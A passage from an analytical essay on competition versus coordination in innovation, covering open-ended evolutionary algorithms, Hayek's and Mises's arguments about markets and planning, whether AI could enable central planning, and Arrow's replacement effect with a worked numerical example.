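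The content of the criterion seems to matter as well as its strictness. In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023), simulated predators became better at catching prey although no score rewarded them for it, but the prey became no better at escaping than chance would explain. The paper suggests that this was partly due to the rule for prey reproduction, and proposes a rule that depends on what the prey do.

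In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that tried to solve them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains that a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. A single run produced a wide variety of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that solved them, without an archive or any description of behaviour. A maze that gains an extra wall can still reproduce as long as some network can solve it. Mazes can therefore drift towards greater difficulty without being rewarded for it, and each new maze gives networks another way to qualify to reproduce.

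Avida's parasites also led their hosts to evolve in new directions, but a parasite benefited by harming its host, whereas a maze and its solver both benefit when the solver succeeds. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for language models. It evolves a population of models alongside a collection of tasks, and discards models that produce gibberish and tasks that no model in the population can solve.

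### Contests within a niche

Another approach keeps competition but limits it to similar designs. MAP-Elites, the algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune that kept the Core War search from narrowing too soon, stores only the best design found in each niche. A designer of walking robots might define the niches by weight and number of legs. The program picks a stored robot at random, alters it, tests the result and identifies its niche. If that niche is empty, the program stores the new robot there. Otherwise, the new robot replaces the existing one only if it performs better. A light two-legged robot therefore competes with other light two-legged robots, but not with a heavy six-legged one.

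This protects new kinds of design while they perform poorly. The first two-legged robot may be slower than every six-legged one, yet it keeps its place, and its descendants may improve or move into other niches. Designs within each niche still compete, which puts pressure on them to improve and removes incumbents. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the general problem as balancing diversity and optimization, because methods that only optimize often converge on one kind of solution.

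The way the designer defines the niches matters a great deal. Lehman and Stanley's goal-based search reduced competition between neural networks with different structures, but it still failed in the hard maze. Different networks can drive a robot into the same dead end, so protecting varied structures did not protect varied behaviour. Pressure to perform remains useful once a good approach exists. Lehman and Stanley report that when Mouret repeated their maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact ones.

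### Filling niches and emptying them

A population may also become better at producing variety, which biologists call greater evolvability. Many explanations of evolvability rely on pressure to adapt. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) looks for a way evolvability could rise without that pressure.

In their simplest model, an organism has only a niche, which is a square on a grid, and an evolvability, which is the chance that it moves to a neighbouring square in each generation. Evolvability started at 0.05, or one move every 20 generations on average, and small mutations raised or lowered it with equal probability. When the total population was fixed but a niche could hold any number of organisms, average evolvability across all organisms did not change. The more evolvable organisms spread further from the starting square, so an observer who sampled one organism from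 each niche would have thought that evolvability had risen.

Lehman and Stanley then started with one organism, gave every organism two offspring and allowed no more than five organisms in each niche. When a niche overfilled, they removed organisms at random, so none had an advantage over the others in its niche. This time the population's average evolvability rose. Lineages that moved more often reached empty niches more often, and their descendants multiplied there. Less mobile lineages stayed in crowded niches, where most offspring died. The same happened with simulated robots, whose niches depended on where they finished in a maze.

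The effect relies on empty niches, so Lehman and Stanley did not expect evolvability to rise if every niche was full from the start. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, extended the model to see what would happen if niches were emptied again. The program wiped out the occupants of all but five randomly chosen niches on a 401 by 401 grid, either every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations or at random times.

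Without extinctions, evolvability levelled off after about 2,000 generations, when the grid was full. With extinctions it kept rising, and it ended higher when they were more frequent. Each extinction spares five niches at random, so a lineage is more likely to survive if it occupies many niches. A lineage that holds 40 per cent of the niches has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of holding at least one of the five survivors, compared with about 5 per cent for a lineage that holds 1 per cent. Lineages that spread quickly between extinctions were therefore the most likely to survive several of them.

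Lehman and Miikkulainen found the same rise in evolvability among maze robots and two-legged walkers, in 60 runs of each treatment. Extinctions every 600 generations also produced significantly more successful robots in both tasks. Runs without extinctions never did significantly better than any treatment with them.

Like the reaper in Tierra, these extinctions removed incumbents without any contest between rivals. But the abstract model gave incumbents unusually strong protection. Residents of a niche reproduced first, and if they filled it, no outsider could enter, however capable. Once the grid was full, only extinction could reopen it. The results therefore show that random removal can restart exploration where rivals cannot get in. They do not show that it works better than removal by a rival, because a world in which challengers could displace residents might not have stagnated. Extinction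 also destroys useful designs along with useless ones, and Lehman and Miikkulainen acknowledge that they made their extinctions more severe and more frequent than natural ones.

### Novelty through merger

Some of the largest changes in the history of life came from organisms joining together. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently and then began living inside another cell. This symbiosis, a close and lasting association between different organisms, became so tight that neither partner can now live alone. Biologists count it among the major evolutionary transitions, in which formerly independent individuals become parts of a larger one. Other examples are the joining of single cells into animals and the formation of insect colonies.

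*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) gives such transitions as possible examples of "transformational" novelty, which requires an observer to add a new concept to the description of a system. A vertebrate species with an extra vertebra is only "exploratory" novelty, because the existing description already covers it. Taylor argues that arms races and other familiar evolutionary processes can keep a population exploring but do not by themselves enlarge the range of what is possible. Whether that range grows depends on the building blocks and the laws of their world. For example, joining batteries in a row only provides more of what one battery delivers, but some other parts can do something quite new when combined.

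Merger is a strong form of coordination, because the parts give up much of their independence and the whole reproduces as a unit. But it doesn't end competition. Cells with mitochondria competed with other cells, and an animal's body has to restrain cells that multiply in ways that harm it, as cancer cells do. The partners had something to offer each other only because their ancestors had developed different abilities while living apart for a very long time. If everything merged early, there would be fewer unlike partners to bring together later.

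### Is limited space just competition?

A critic could object that these experiments never removed competition. If competition means succeeding at another's expense, limited space creates it whenever there are more candidates than places. In the 2013 models, each niche held only five organisms, so an organism that took the last place kept others out. In Chromaria, once the queue of parents was full, each new parent displaced the oldest.

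The objection is right that limited places create a form of competition, but the experiments removed an important part of it, the reward for skill. Survival within Lehman and Stanley's niches worked like a lottery for scarce tickets, which has losers but gives no one a reason to improve. In one set of robot experiments, they also compared niches based on behaviour with niches assigned by a random number generator. Places were limited in both, but evolvability rose significantly higher when the niches depended on behaviour. Scarcity alone was therefore not enough to produce the larger rise, and evolvability benefited when a robot could escape a crowded niche by doing something different.

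The same is true of a later version of the maze experiment. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) reports that Stanley capped the number of solvers that could qualify through any one maze. The cap kept solvers from all settling on the easiest maze, and the mazes became more diverse and more difficult. A funding agency could similarly limit the number of projects it supports on any one approach, without ranking the approaches against one another.

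Still, the more evolvable lineages won a kind of competition, because they reached empty niches first and closed them to slower lineages. Lehman and Miikkulainen describe the recovery after an extinction as "indirect biotic competition". The experiments show that novelty can continue without fights and without ranking designs by merit, but not that it can continue without scarcity, which no authority with a finite budget could abolish.

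They also do not show that selection is unnecessary. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulates technologies that change together with the range of problems and resources open to them. In this model, growth continued without limit only if that range kept expanding. This required chance to keep the system from settling down and significant selection pressure in favour of changes that opened up new possibilities. Such selection does not have to involve rivals competing, but it must favour changes that expand the range over those that do not.

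### Who decides what counts as different?

The success of these systems depends a good deal on which differences their designer chooses to count. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs when it described each robot by its final position, but in only 11 of 40 when it used the robot's distance from the goal. The distance measure treated robots in far-apart places as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so the search overlooked many of the intermediate behaviours that could have led to a solution. Recording the final position imprecisely did much less harm. With a grid that distinguished only 16 places, the search took about three times as long but still usually solved the maze.

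Taylor points out that novelty search and minimal criterion methods drop the usual goal but keep an evaluator outside the evolving system. That evaluator can change only in ways its designer has provided for. In nature, organisms and their surroundings determine what succeeds, and evolution can alter both. Minimal criterion coevolution is partly like this, because new mazes create new tests for the solvers, but the rule that some solver must be able to complete each maze never changes.

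A fixed evaluator usually also works within a fixed range of possibilities. *Open-endedness*, a 2017 O'Reilly essay by Stanley, Lehman and Soros, admits that even algorithms designed for creative divergence "run out of steam pretty fast". They eventually exhaust whatever is new in their search space.

Language models offer a way to loosen both limits. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a model trained on human writing to judge which tasks a learning agent would find worthwhile, since nobody has managed to define "interesting" in a formula. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also uses language models to invent the tasks. The system picks a task at random from an archive of past successes and failures, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and prompts a language model to propose a new one that the agent could learn. It then turns the proposal into code for a simulated world. A language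 model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. Otherwise, the agent trains on it, and the result goes into the archive.

The procedure resembles novelty search but replaces the distance formula with human-like judgement. This is meant to reject trivial variations, such as kicking a ball into a goal from a slightly different position, which a formula might keep rewarding indefinitely. Because the tasks are written as code, they could in principle include any world that a computer can simulate, although the first version used only one physics simulator. One type of evaluator does all the judging, so the quality of its judgements limits the approach.

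There is some evidence that taste is widely shared, at least in mathematics. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which theorems contributors to a large library of computer-checked mathematics had marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems or called by a name. A statistical model used features such as the length of a proof and the range of subfields it drew on. Given one theorem that mathematicians had singled out and one they had not, the model ranked the recognised theorem higher in 78 to 83 per cent of pairs, depending on the kind of recognition. One common set of weights kept 91 to 99 per cent of the model's advantage over chance. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the model's rankings.

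If tastes overlap this much, a single evaluator could make many of the decisions that a community would make. But Gangloff cautions that people in one culture may agree because they have learned to value the same things. A language model given the proofs did about as well as the statistical model, and did better only on the curated lists, where it benefited from knowing which results people already teach and celebrate. That knowledge reflects earlier judgements, so it may be of little help with an idea that the earlier judges would have missed.

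Language models are also inconsistent judges of novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of research ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper whose originality reviewers had praised. The other came from a paper whose originality they had disputed, or from an AI system with no access to the literature. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy could shift by more than 50 percentage points, and a change of instructions that helped one model harmed another. Looking up related work or reasoning for longer helped little.

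Newer models may be steadier. But if one authority relied on one model with one set of instructions, an arbitrary choice of wording could lead it to misjudge many ideas in the same way. Using several different judges would reduce that risk.

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that whether agents compete or judge one another's work, each still has to guess which line of enquiry has more to yield. In their view, social interaction therefore only decentralizes the problem. They model learning as the discovery of ever shorter programs that reproduce the same data, and prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. An evaluator who followed this rule would usually be right to abandon a line that had long been stuck. But when the rule was wrong about a particular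 line, a single evaluator would close it everywhere at once, whereas among several evaluators with different amounts of patience, one might keep it open.

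## What did Hayek think only competition could discover?

An evaluator may abandon a promising line of enquiry because nobody can know beforehand where it would have led. Friedrich Hayek based his defence of competition on this kind of ignorance in a 1968 lecture, which Marcellus Snow translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). The lecture is mainly about markets, but Hayek began with contests in general. He observed that it would be absurd to hold a sporting event, an examination or a poetry contest if we knew in advance who would win.

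Economists often assume that costs, techniques and people's wants are known "data". Hayek also conceded that if anyone did know all of this, market competition would be a very wasteful way of using it. Several firms would prepare to serve the same customers, though only one could win them, when a planner could simply have ordered the best result. Competition is therefore worthwhile only when people don't know the relevant facts and it reveals facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused.

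Hayek therefore thought competition matters only insofar as its results are unpredictable and differ from anything someone could have aimed at deliberately. Such a process is bound to disappoint some participants, and he thought it worked through these disappointments. A firm that expected to sell 10,000 kettles and sells 2,000 will change its plans, and so will its suppliers. As everyone makes such corrections, people's expectations come to fit one another better. For the same reason, he thought prices were useful chiefly for showing people what to work on, and only secondarily for making them work harder. A person's income may have to fall through no fault of their own, because other people's wants have changed.

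Hayek also described how discoveries spread. A few people try a new method, and if it succeeds, their competitors have to copy it or lose income. He called this "impersonal coercion" and believed that instructions or commands could not change people's habits in the same way. If the majority can stop the few from experimenting, nobody discovers the new method.

### Existing knowledge and new knowledge

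Hayek's better-known essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is about how a society can use what its members already know. Much of this is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship about to sail half empty. A central office that works from statistics loses such details, because statistics group together things that differ in quality and location. Prices let people coordinate without collecting the details in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users worldwide use less of it without needing to know why.

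The 1968 lecture goes further by including facts that nobody knows yet. Suppose a small firm launches an electric cargo bicycle for parents taking their children to school. A local workshop has a welding machine that is free on Fridays, a dealer has surplus batteries, and a shopkeeper has heard parents complain about parking. A planner who received perfect reports could have collected all these facts before the launch, because somebody already knew each of them. But nobody knew whether families would give up a second car for this bicycle at this price. Parents could have answered a questionnaire, but they had never lived with such a bicycle and might have been wrong about what they would do.

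Suppose few parents buy the bicycle, but plumbers do, because they can carry tools on it to streets where they can't park a van. A rival then designs a version for plumbers. The first firm had not asked whether plumbers wanted a cargo bicycle, and the plumbers may not have known themselves. Hayek had this kind of result in mind when he said that competition has to discover which things are goods at all, and how scarce or valuable they are. He added that much of a person's skill is the ability to notice such openings. People couldn't list this skill for a government agency, and they can use it effectively only when they have prices to guide them.

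The discovery about plumbers required a trial, but a state bicycle works with no rivals could have run one by selling a small batch. To show that competition is necessary, Hayek also needed an argument about who may start a trial and who decides whether it continues. He had given one in the debate on central planning.

### A benefit that nobody can measure

Hayek admitted that nobody can verify the merits of competition in the cases that matter. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an observer would have to know all the facts it could have discovered, and would then not need competition. A researcher could set up an artificial test and hide the answers from the competitors, but Hayek doubted that the result would be worth the effort. The Avida experiments were of this kind, since the researchers already knew that EQU could be found.

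Hayek thought one could check whether societies that use competition discover more than others, and he concluded from the history of civilization that the answer was "emphatically in the affirmative". He compared competition to the methods of science, which nobody can prove scientifically but people accept because they have given better results than the alternatives. The historical evidence is weaker than he thought. Societies that rely on competition also differ from others in wealth, law and education, so a simple comparison cannot show how much competition contributed.

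Hayek also conceded that the market produces less than would be possible if all the knowledge that anyone "possessed or could acquire" were available at one central point and could be entered into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge the market by this standard, because no known method can reach it. He thought the market should be judged "from the bottom up", by comparing it with other available methods.

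A centre might be able to collect what people already know, but the words "or could acquire" also cover the results of trials that nobody has carried out. A centre that already had those results would have no reason to experiment. Hayek's conclusion is also provisional, because his standard requires a new comparison for each new method of coordination.

### From Mises to the computer

The debate about planning began in Vienna after the First World War. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown central planning of a complex economy to be feasible, and that money might even become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people under socialism could trade consumer goods, but argued that the community would own all the means of production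 and never sell them, so machines, mines and raw materials would have no prices.

Mises argued that without prices, planners would be unable to compare complicated projects. A farmer who lives alone can judge directly whether to spend more time on cattle or on hunting. A planner choosing between using a river for electricity and extending a coal mine must compare different quantities of steel, machinery and labour over many years, with no common unit for adding them up.

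The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in 1936 that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error. A central board would announce prices for the means of production, which managers would have to treat as fixed. Managers would use the cheapest method and expand output until an extra unit cost as much to make as it sold for. If factories wanted 1,200 tonnes of copper at the announced price but mines offered only 1,000, the board would raise the price. If there were a surplus, it would lower the price. The board would keep adjusting until supply and demand matched.

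Hayek's 1940 reply, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), was partly about speed and detail. He thought the method might be reasonable if conditions hardly changed. But by the time the board had collected reports, resolved contradictions and published new prices, conditions would have changed. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, so managers could not respond to a local shortage. Manufacturers rarely make the same ship, building or special machine twice in a short time, so to price one, the board would have to examine the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer.

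Another of his objections would apply even to a very fast board. Lange's managers were supposed to use the cheapest method, but somebody first has to discover it, sometimes almost from day to day, and the discoverer is often not the person running the existing plant. In a competitive market, an outsider with a cheaper method can enter at their own risk and attract customers by charging less. Under Lange's scheme, only the board can lower the price, so the outsider has to convince the board that the method is cheaper before running the experiment that would prove it.

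Managers would also have to convince the authority that they had done as well as possible. Hayek expected them to care more about being able to justify a decision than about being right in the end. If a risky project failed, someone else would judge whether the manager had been justified in trying it, so managers would tend to avoid risks.

In a market, the maker of the cargo bicycle needs only one willing investor and enough customers, even if most experts think the idea is foolish. But if every bank uses the same formula to assess loans, the maker may be no better off with twenty banks than with one board.

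In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange returned to an older objection that nobody could solve the thousands of equations needed to find the right prices. He now answered that a computer could solve them in less than a second, and that the market looked like a computing device from before electronics. He acknowledged that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer and that the actual market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

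Lange thought that markets were a poor guide to long-term investment because current prices reflect current conditions, which investment changes. His example was television, where the new industry created the demand for sets. But the example is also a problem for the computer, because before television existed, nobody had data on how many sets people would want. Lange wanted economic policy to guide such investments, with the help of calculated future prices. An inventor who disagreed with the policy would then be in the same position as Hayek's outsider.

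Economists still disagree about the main problem with central planning. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) presents Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela's view that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. Gmeiner (2020) describes a dispute between Leland Yeager and Joseph Salerno. Yeager believed that planning would be possible if someone could centralize the knowledge that prices convey. Salerno disagreed, arguing that without private property people cannot act as they would in a market, so even a successful calculation would produce a different result.

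Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who advocate computerized planning, wrote in 1993 that planning needs the right hardware and software, but also incentives for people to supply accurate information (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*). A factory manager who expects a high output figure to bring a higher target next year, for example, has a reason to understate what the factory can do.

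### Does AI change the answer?

AI has revived the hope that a planner could have the knowledge Hayek thought impossible to centralize. The Financial Times imagined a super-AI with data on every transaction and said it "would surely bury Hayek". Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) reports a reply from the economist Saifedean Ammous, who says the real problem, as Mises explained, is the absence of property rights. On this view, however much the planner knows, profit and loss are meaningless unless an owner bears them.

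*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study when AI would make central control more efficient. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The managers can put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Afterwards, everyone bargains over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can demand more, because she could run it without headquarters, so she has a stronger reason to learn.

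If local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the model favours local ownership, as Hayek would have expected. If AI can turn that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, two quantities become important. The first, λ, is the factor by which directing the cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain on her own. Central ownership is certain to do better if:

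λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the bargaining rule, which gives a weight of 1/2 to a manager's value on her own and 1/6 to her value together with headquarters. If she could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to multiply the value by more than 1.6. Central ownership may also do better below this threshold, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

In a larger version, headquarters oversees N similar cafés but can process information about only K of them. The condition becomes:

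λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and α still at one fifth, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can process 50 cafés and about 1.2 if it can process all 100. AI therefore favours centralization both by making local knowledge transferable and by increasing the amount headquarters can process.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe the effects of earlier technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. In American retailing, the four largest firms' market share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. This evidence is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show what more powerful AI will do.

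The model is a better answer to Hayek's 1945 essay than to his 1968 lecture. Its managers can invest in learning, but the model specifies beforehand how much that learning will be worth, so it cannot represent an unexpected result like the plumbers' interest in cargo bicycles. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that local decisions may have an advantage in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

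Other recent work emphasizes the limits of collected data. Acemoglu (2023) points out that Hayek was concerned as much with how information is created as with how it is used. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026) argues that people who think large AI models have made Hayek's problem obsolete misunderstand those models' capabilities. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines described productive knowledge as tacit, local, fleeting and privately held, and said that a centralized intelligence would have the same difficulty collecting it as a central planner (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Café Hayek).

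It is uncertain how much of this knowledge must remain local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of AI systems that learn unstated skills from recordings of people at work. A good enough model of customers might also have predicted that plumbers would buy the bicycle. Hayek justified competition only by ignorance, so his case weakens wherever prediction can replace a trial. It remains strongest for inventions unlike anything in the records, and these are especially important for open-ended innovation.

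*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that abolishing the market would remove entrepreneurs, whose initiative neither AI nor careful planning could recreate. This seems too strong, because AI agents could also search for opportunities that others had missed. But they would need their own budgets and permission to act against the planner's expectations, and granting them both would restore part of what the market provided.

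### Fast plans and slow tests

Even a café chain that plans everything centrally can lose its customers to another chain. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern uses this fact to explain why firms run on commands if markets coordinate activity so well, a puzzle associated with the economist Ronald Coase. Gwern argues that a market can compare offers, but somebody has to think of them first. Firms develop offers by planning, and large firms now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables.

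On this account, a fast inner process works within limits set by a slow outer test. Bankruptcy is one such test. On its own it would be a terrible way to learn, because it shows that something went wrong but not which of a firm's millions of decisions was responsible. Firms therefore rely on inner measures, such as a product's number of daily users. These give quick, detailed guidance but can mislead, since a firm may attract millions of users who never pay. If its managers keep following the wrong measure, bankruptcy eventually stops them.

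Gwern gives an example from AI research in which DeepMind trained 30 agents to play a capture-the-flag video game. During each match, agents learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. They learned much faster this way than from the final result alone, but an agent could collect many points and still lose. The researchers therefore added an outer loop like the one in PBT-NCA, except that it selected agents by how often they won. The altered copies could differ in how much they valued each event, so selection gradually improved the inner rewards.

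The outer test works less well for firms, because they cannot copy themselves accurately. A new branch may lack whatever made its parent successful. Gwern therefore thinks that bankruptcy maintains a minimum standard and perhaps produces modest improvement, but doesn't make firms evolve steadily as organisms do. The test can also be very slow, as a large company may take decades to fail.

A singleton could let firms within its territory go bankrupt, and its ideas would still face physical tests. A badly designed bridge would collapse, and a false theory of disease would lead to useless medicines. But the singleton would decide which firms to rescue, which research to fund and what to count as success. If it decided badly, the only outer test it could not suspend might be the collapse of the whole civilization. With no other civilization, there might be nobody left to learn from the collapse,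 whereas when one firm goes bankrupt, others can learn from its mistakes and take over its customers.

Survival is also a poor test of inventiveness. A singleton could feed everyone, protect itself from natural disasters and still invent nothing important for a thousand years. This would not necessarily threaten its survival, though it might if there were a more inventive rival.

But rivalry between states is also a poor test. Gwern observes that large cultures rarely die out, so selection among them has little effect on most of their practices. A war may also destroy the more inventive side. Internal opposition might provide a faster check. Gwern quotes Leon Trotsky's complaint that the Soviet bureaucracy had escaped control by both the market and Soviet democracy. Voters who could dismiss the planners would provide an outer test within a singleton, as long as the planners could not abolish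 the vote.

### What Hayek left out

Hayek's lecture on discovery deals little with invention. He expressly set aside the role of competition in technological progress and began with economies in which most techniques are already known. The economist Ulrich Witt examines this omission in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013). In a 2011 working version, he distinguishes "situational" knowledge, about which plans can succeed under present conditions, from "technological" knowledge, about new products, methods and resources. For example, finding out that plumbers will buy cargo bicycles yields situational knowledge, while inventing a lighter motor for those bicycles yields technological knowledge.

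Witt argues that the two kinds of discovery affect an economy differently. Price competition reduces profits and brings people's plans into line. Firms that have lost their profits then look for innovations to restore them, and a successful innovation upsets everyone else's plans again. Hayek described only the first of these processes. He therefore overlooked an important consequence of his own starting point. If nobody can predict the results of competition, nobody can know that they will be beneficial.

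An innovation may ruin competitors or make workers' skills worthless. Because nobody knows which inventions are coming, people can't buy private insurance against these losses. Hayek saw demands for "social justice" mainly as attempts by certain groups to protect their position. Witt suggests that many voters support welfare payments because they substitute for the missing insurance.

An innovation may also harm people who have no part in the market for it. Chlorofluorocarbons were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers had sold them on a large scale for years before anyone learned that they damaged the ozone layer. A government cannot tax or regulate a harm that nobody has imagined. Forbidding every major innovation that might have unknown effects would take away the innovator's freedom, but permitting them may expose other people to harm to which they never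 agreed. Witt concludes that the principles of market liberalism cannot resolve this dilemma.

Witt accepts that competition produces innovation. He thinks it greatly promotes economic growth and that new technology may be the market's most important product in the long run. But he questions whether people should always welcome the results. His criticism also means that evidence for competition as a source of inventions has to come from somewhere other than Hayek's lecture. Witt's account suggests one way coordination could help. He mentions that medieval guilds used bans on innovation to protect their members, and people with public insurance against losses from innovation might have less reason to demand such bans.

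Witt also notes that Hayek later argued separately that whole societies compete, and that those with better rules of conduct gain wealth or population. That argument would favour having rivals at the top level, but critics have found it sketchy. The argument in the 1968 lecture requires only that people can compete under laws that protect them and their property, and a singleton could in principle provide such laws.

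### If computing and communication were unlimited

If a central authority had unlimited computing power and could exchange messages instantly with everyone, Hayek's objections about slow and crude prices would disappear. The authority could set a separate price for every ship and change it every second. It could also tell each user of tin how much to save. Most of the 1945 argument would also no longer hold, provided that people or machines could put local knowledge into a form the authority could use.

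People would still have reason to misreport what they know wherever they could gain by lying. This problem arises from conflicting interests, so it would be more serious in a world republic than in a machine whose parts all had the same aim. The argument from property rights would also still apply, since it does not depend on computing power. But it concerns whether planners can calculate profit and loss as owners do, and an authority that could not do this might waste resources and still produce inventions.

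Trials would also remain necessary. A computer can work out the consequences of the data it has, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has taken. It might predict how people would react to a new product by simulating them in detail, but only if it had enough accurate information about them. This part of Hayek's argument supports experiments no matter who runs them, and a central authority could run many.

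His point about the outsider is more specific to competition. More computing power would help the authority assess a new idea, but an outsider whose idea it wrongly rejected would have nobody else to approach. The damage would depend on how often the authority was wrong and whether it would support ideas it expected to fail. Hayek did not estimate the damage, and by his reasoning nobody could measure it directly, because the discoveries the authority had prevented would remain unknown.

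## Do firms innovate more when they face rivals?

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what the same invention would earn for a monopolist and for an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains less, because part of the profit from the invention only replaces profit the monopolist was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect. Hayek's outsider fails when an authority misjudges a good idea, but the replacement effect weakens the monopolist's incentive to invent even if everyone judges the idea perfectly.

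### A worked example

Suppose a product's price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut that to 10. If c is the unit cost, a monopolist makes a profit of (100 − Q − c) × Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − c)/2. Before the invention, the monopolist sells 20 units at a price of 80 and makes 20 × 20 = 400. Afterwards it sells 45 units at 55 and makes 45 × 45 = 2,025, so the invention is worth 2,025 − 400 = 1,625 to the monopolist.

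In a competitive industry, firms undercut one another until the price falls to 60, where they sell 40 units and make no profit. An outsider who invents the cheaper method can charge these firms a royalty on every unit. The most profitable royalty is 45, which brings the price to 55. Because this is below the old price, firms using the new method take over the market. The industry sells 45 units and the outsider collects 2,025, all of which is a gain because the outsider had no earlier profit to lose.

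A planner who counts all benefits would include those to buyers. If the planner always sets the price equal to the unit cost, someone willing to pay 100 for a product that costs 60 gains 40, and the gain shrinks steadily to zero for the last buyer. The total benefit before the invention is therefore the area of a triangle, 40 × 40/2 = 800. After the invention, people buy 90 units at 10, and the total benefit is 90 × 90/2 = 4,050.

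| Who decides | Value before | Value after | Gain from inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 400 | 2,025 | 1,625 |
| Outsider | 0 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Planner | 800 | 4,050 | 3,250 |

If the research costs 1,000, all three will pay for it. If it costs 1,800, the monopolist will refuse, and if it costs 2,500, only the planner will go ahead. The monopolist passes up some worthwhile inventions but still makes the cheaper ones, so the replacement effect is a reason to expect monopoly to slow invention but not stop it.

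The effect also depends on the size of the invention. If the new method only cut the cost from 60 to 50, the monopolist would gain 225 and the outsider 400. The gap would be 175, compared with 400 for the larger invention, but the outsider's gain would be almost twice the monopolist's, while for the larger invention it is only a quarter larger. Arrow proved that, in general, as inventions get larger, the gap grows until it equals the monopolist's old profit, while the ratio between the two gains shrinks.

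The planner's figure depends on generous assumptions. A planner who charges only 10 per unit recovers none of the research cost, so the money must come from elsewhere, such as taxes, and the calculation ignores any harm those taxes do. The planner must also know the demand for the product and what the invention will achieve, and must care about the buyers' benefit as much as a firm cares about its profit. Under the outsider's royalty, society gains 2,237.5. The remaining 1,012.5 is lost because the price of 55 deters people from buying units that are worth more to them than they cost to make.

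Arrow concluded that even competitive industries invest too little in research, and that a government or some other body outside the market should pay for much of it. He also thought that researchers facing great uncertainty should start with a wide variety of projects and gradually drop the less promising ones, using the results of every project to decide. This requires researchers to share their results freely, which firms that make money by selling their discoveries have reason not to do. But Arrow did not assume that real governments would manage research this well. He cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that they tend to avoid risky research and centralize too much.

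### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Twenty years before Arrow, Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some power over their markets drive innovation. They can pay for research out of their profits, employ specialists and survive a failed project. A small firm in a perfectly competitive industry has no such profits, and rivals may copy its inventions before it recovers its costs. Schumpeter regarded a temporary monopoly as the inventor's reward. He expected new products and methods to keep destroying the positions of established firms, a process he called "creative destruction".

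Arrow accepted part of this. Research projects are hard to insure because a researcher who is paid in full after a failure has less reason to succeed, but a large company with many small projects can act as its own insurer. Arrow also acknowledged that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value. In the worked example, if everyone could copy the outsider's method for free, the price would fall to 10 and the outsider would earn no royalties, while the monopolist would still gain 1,625. The outsider has the stronger incentive only if it can collect more than about 80 per cent of the royalties.

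The two economists looked at profits at different times. Rivalry makes invention more attractive by reducing what a firm earns if it doesn't invent, but less attractive by reducing what the firm earns after it does.

### The inverted U

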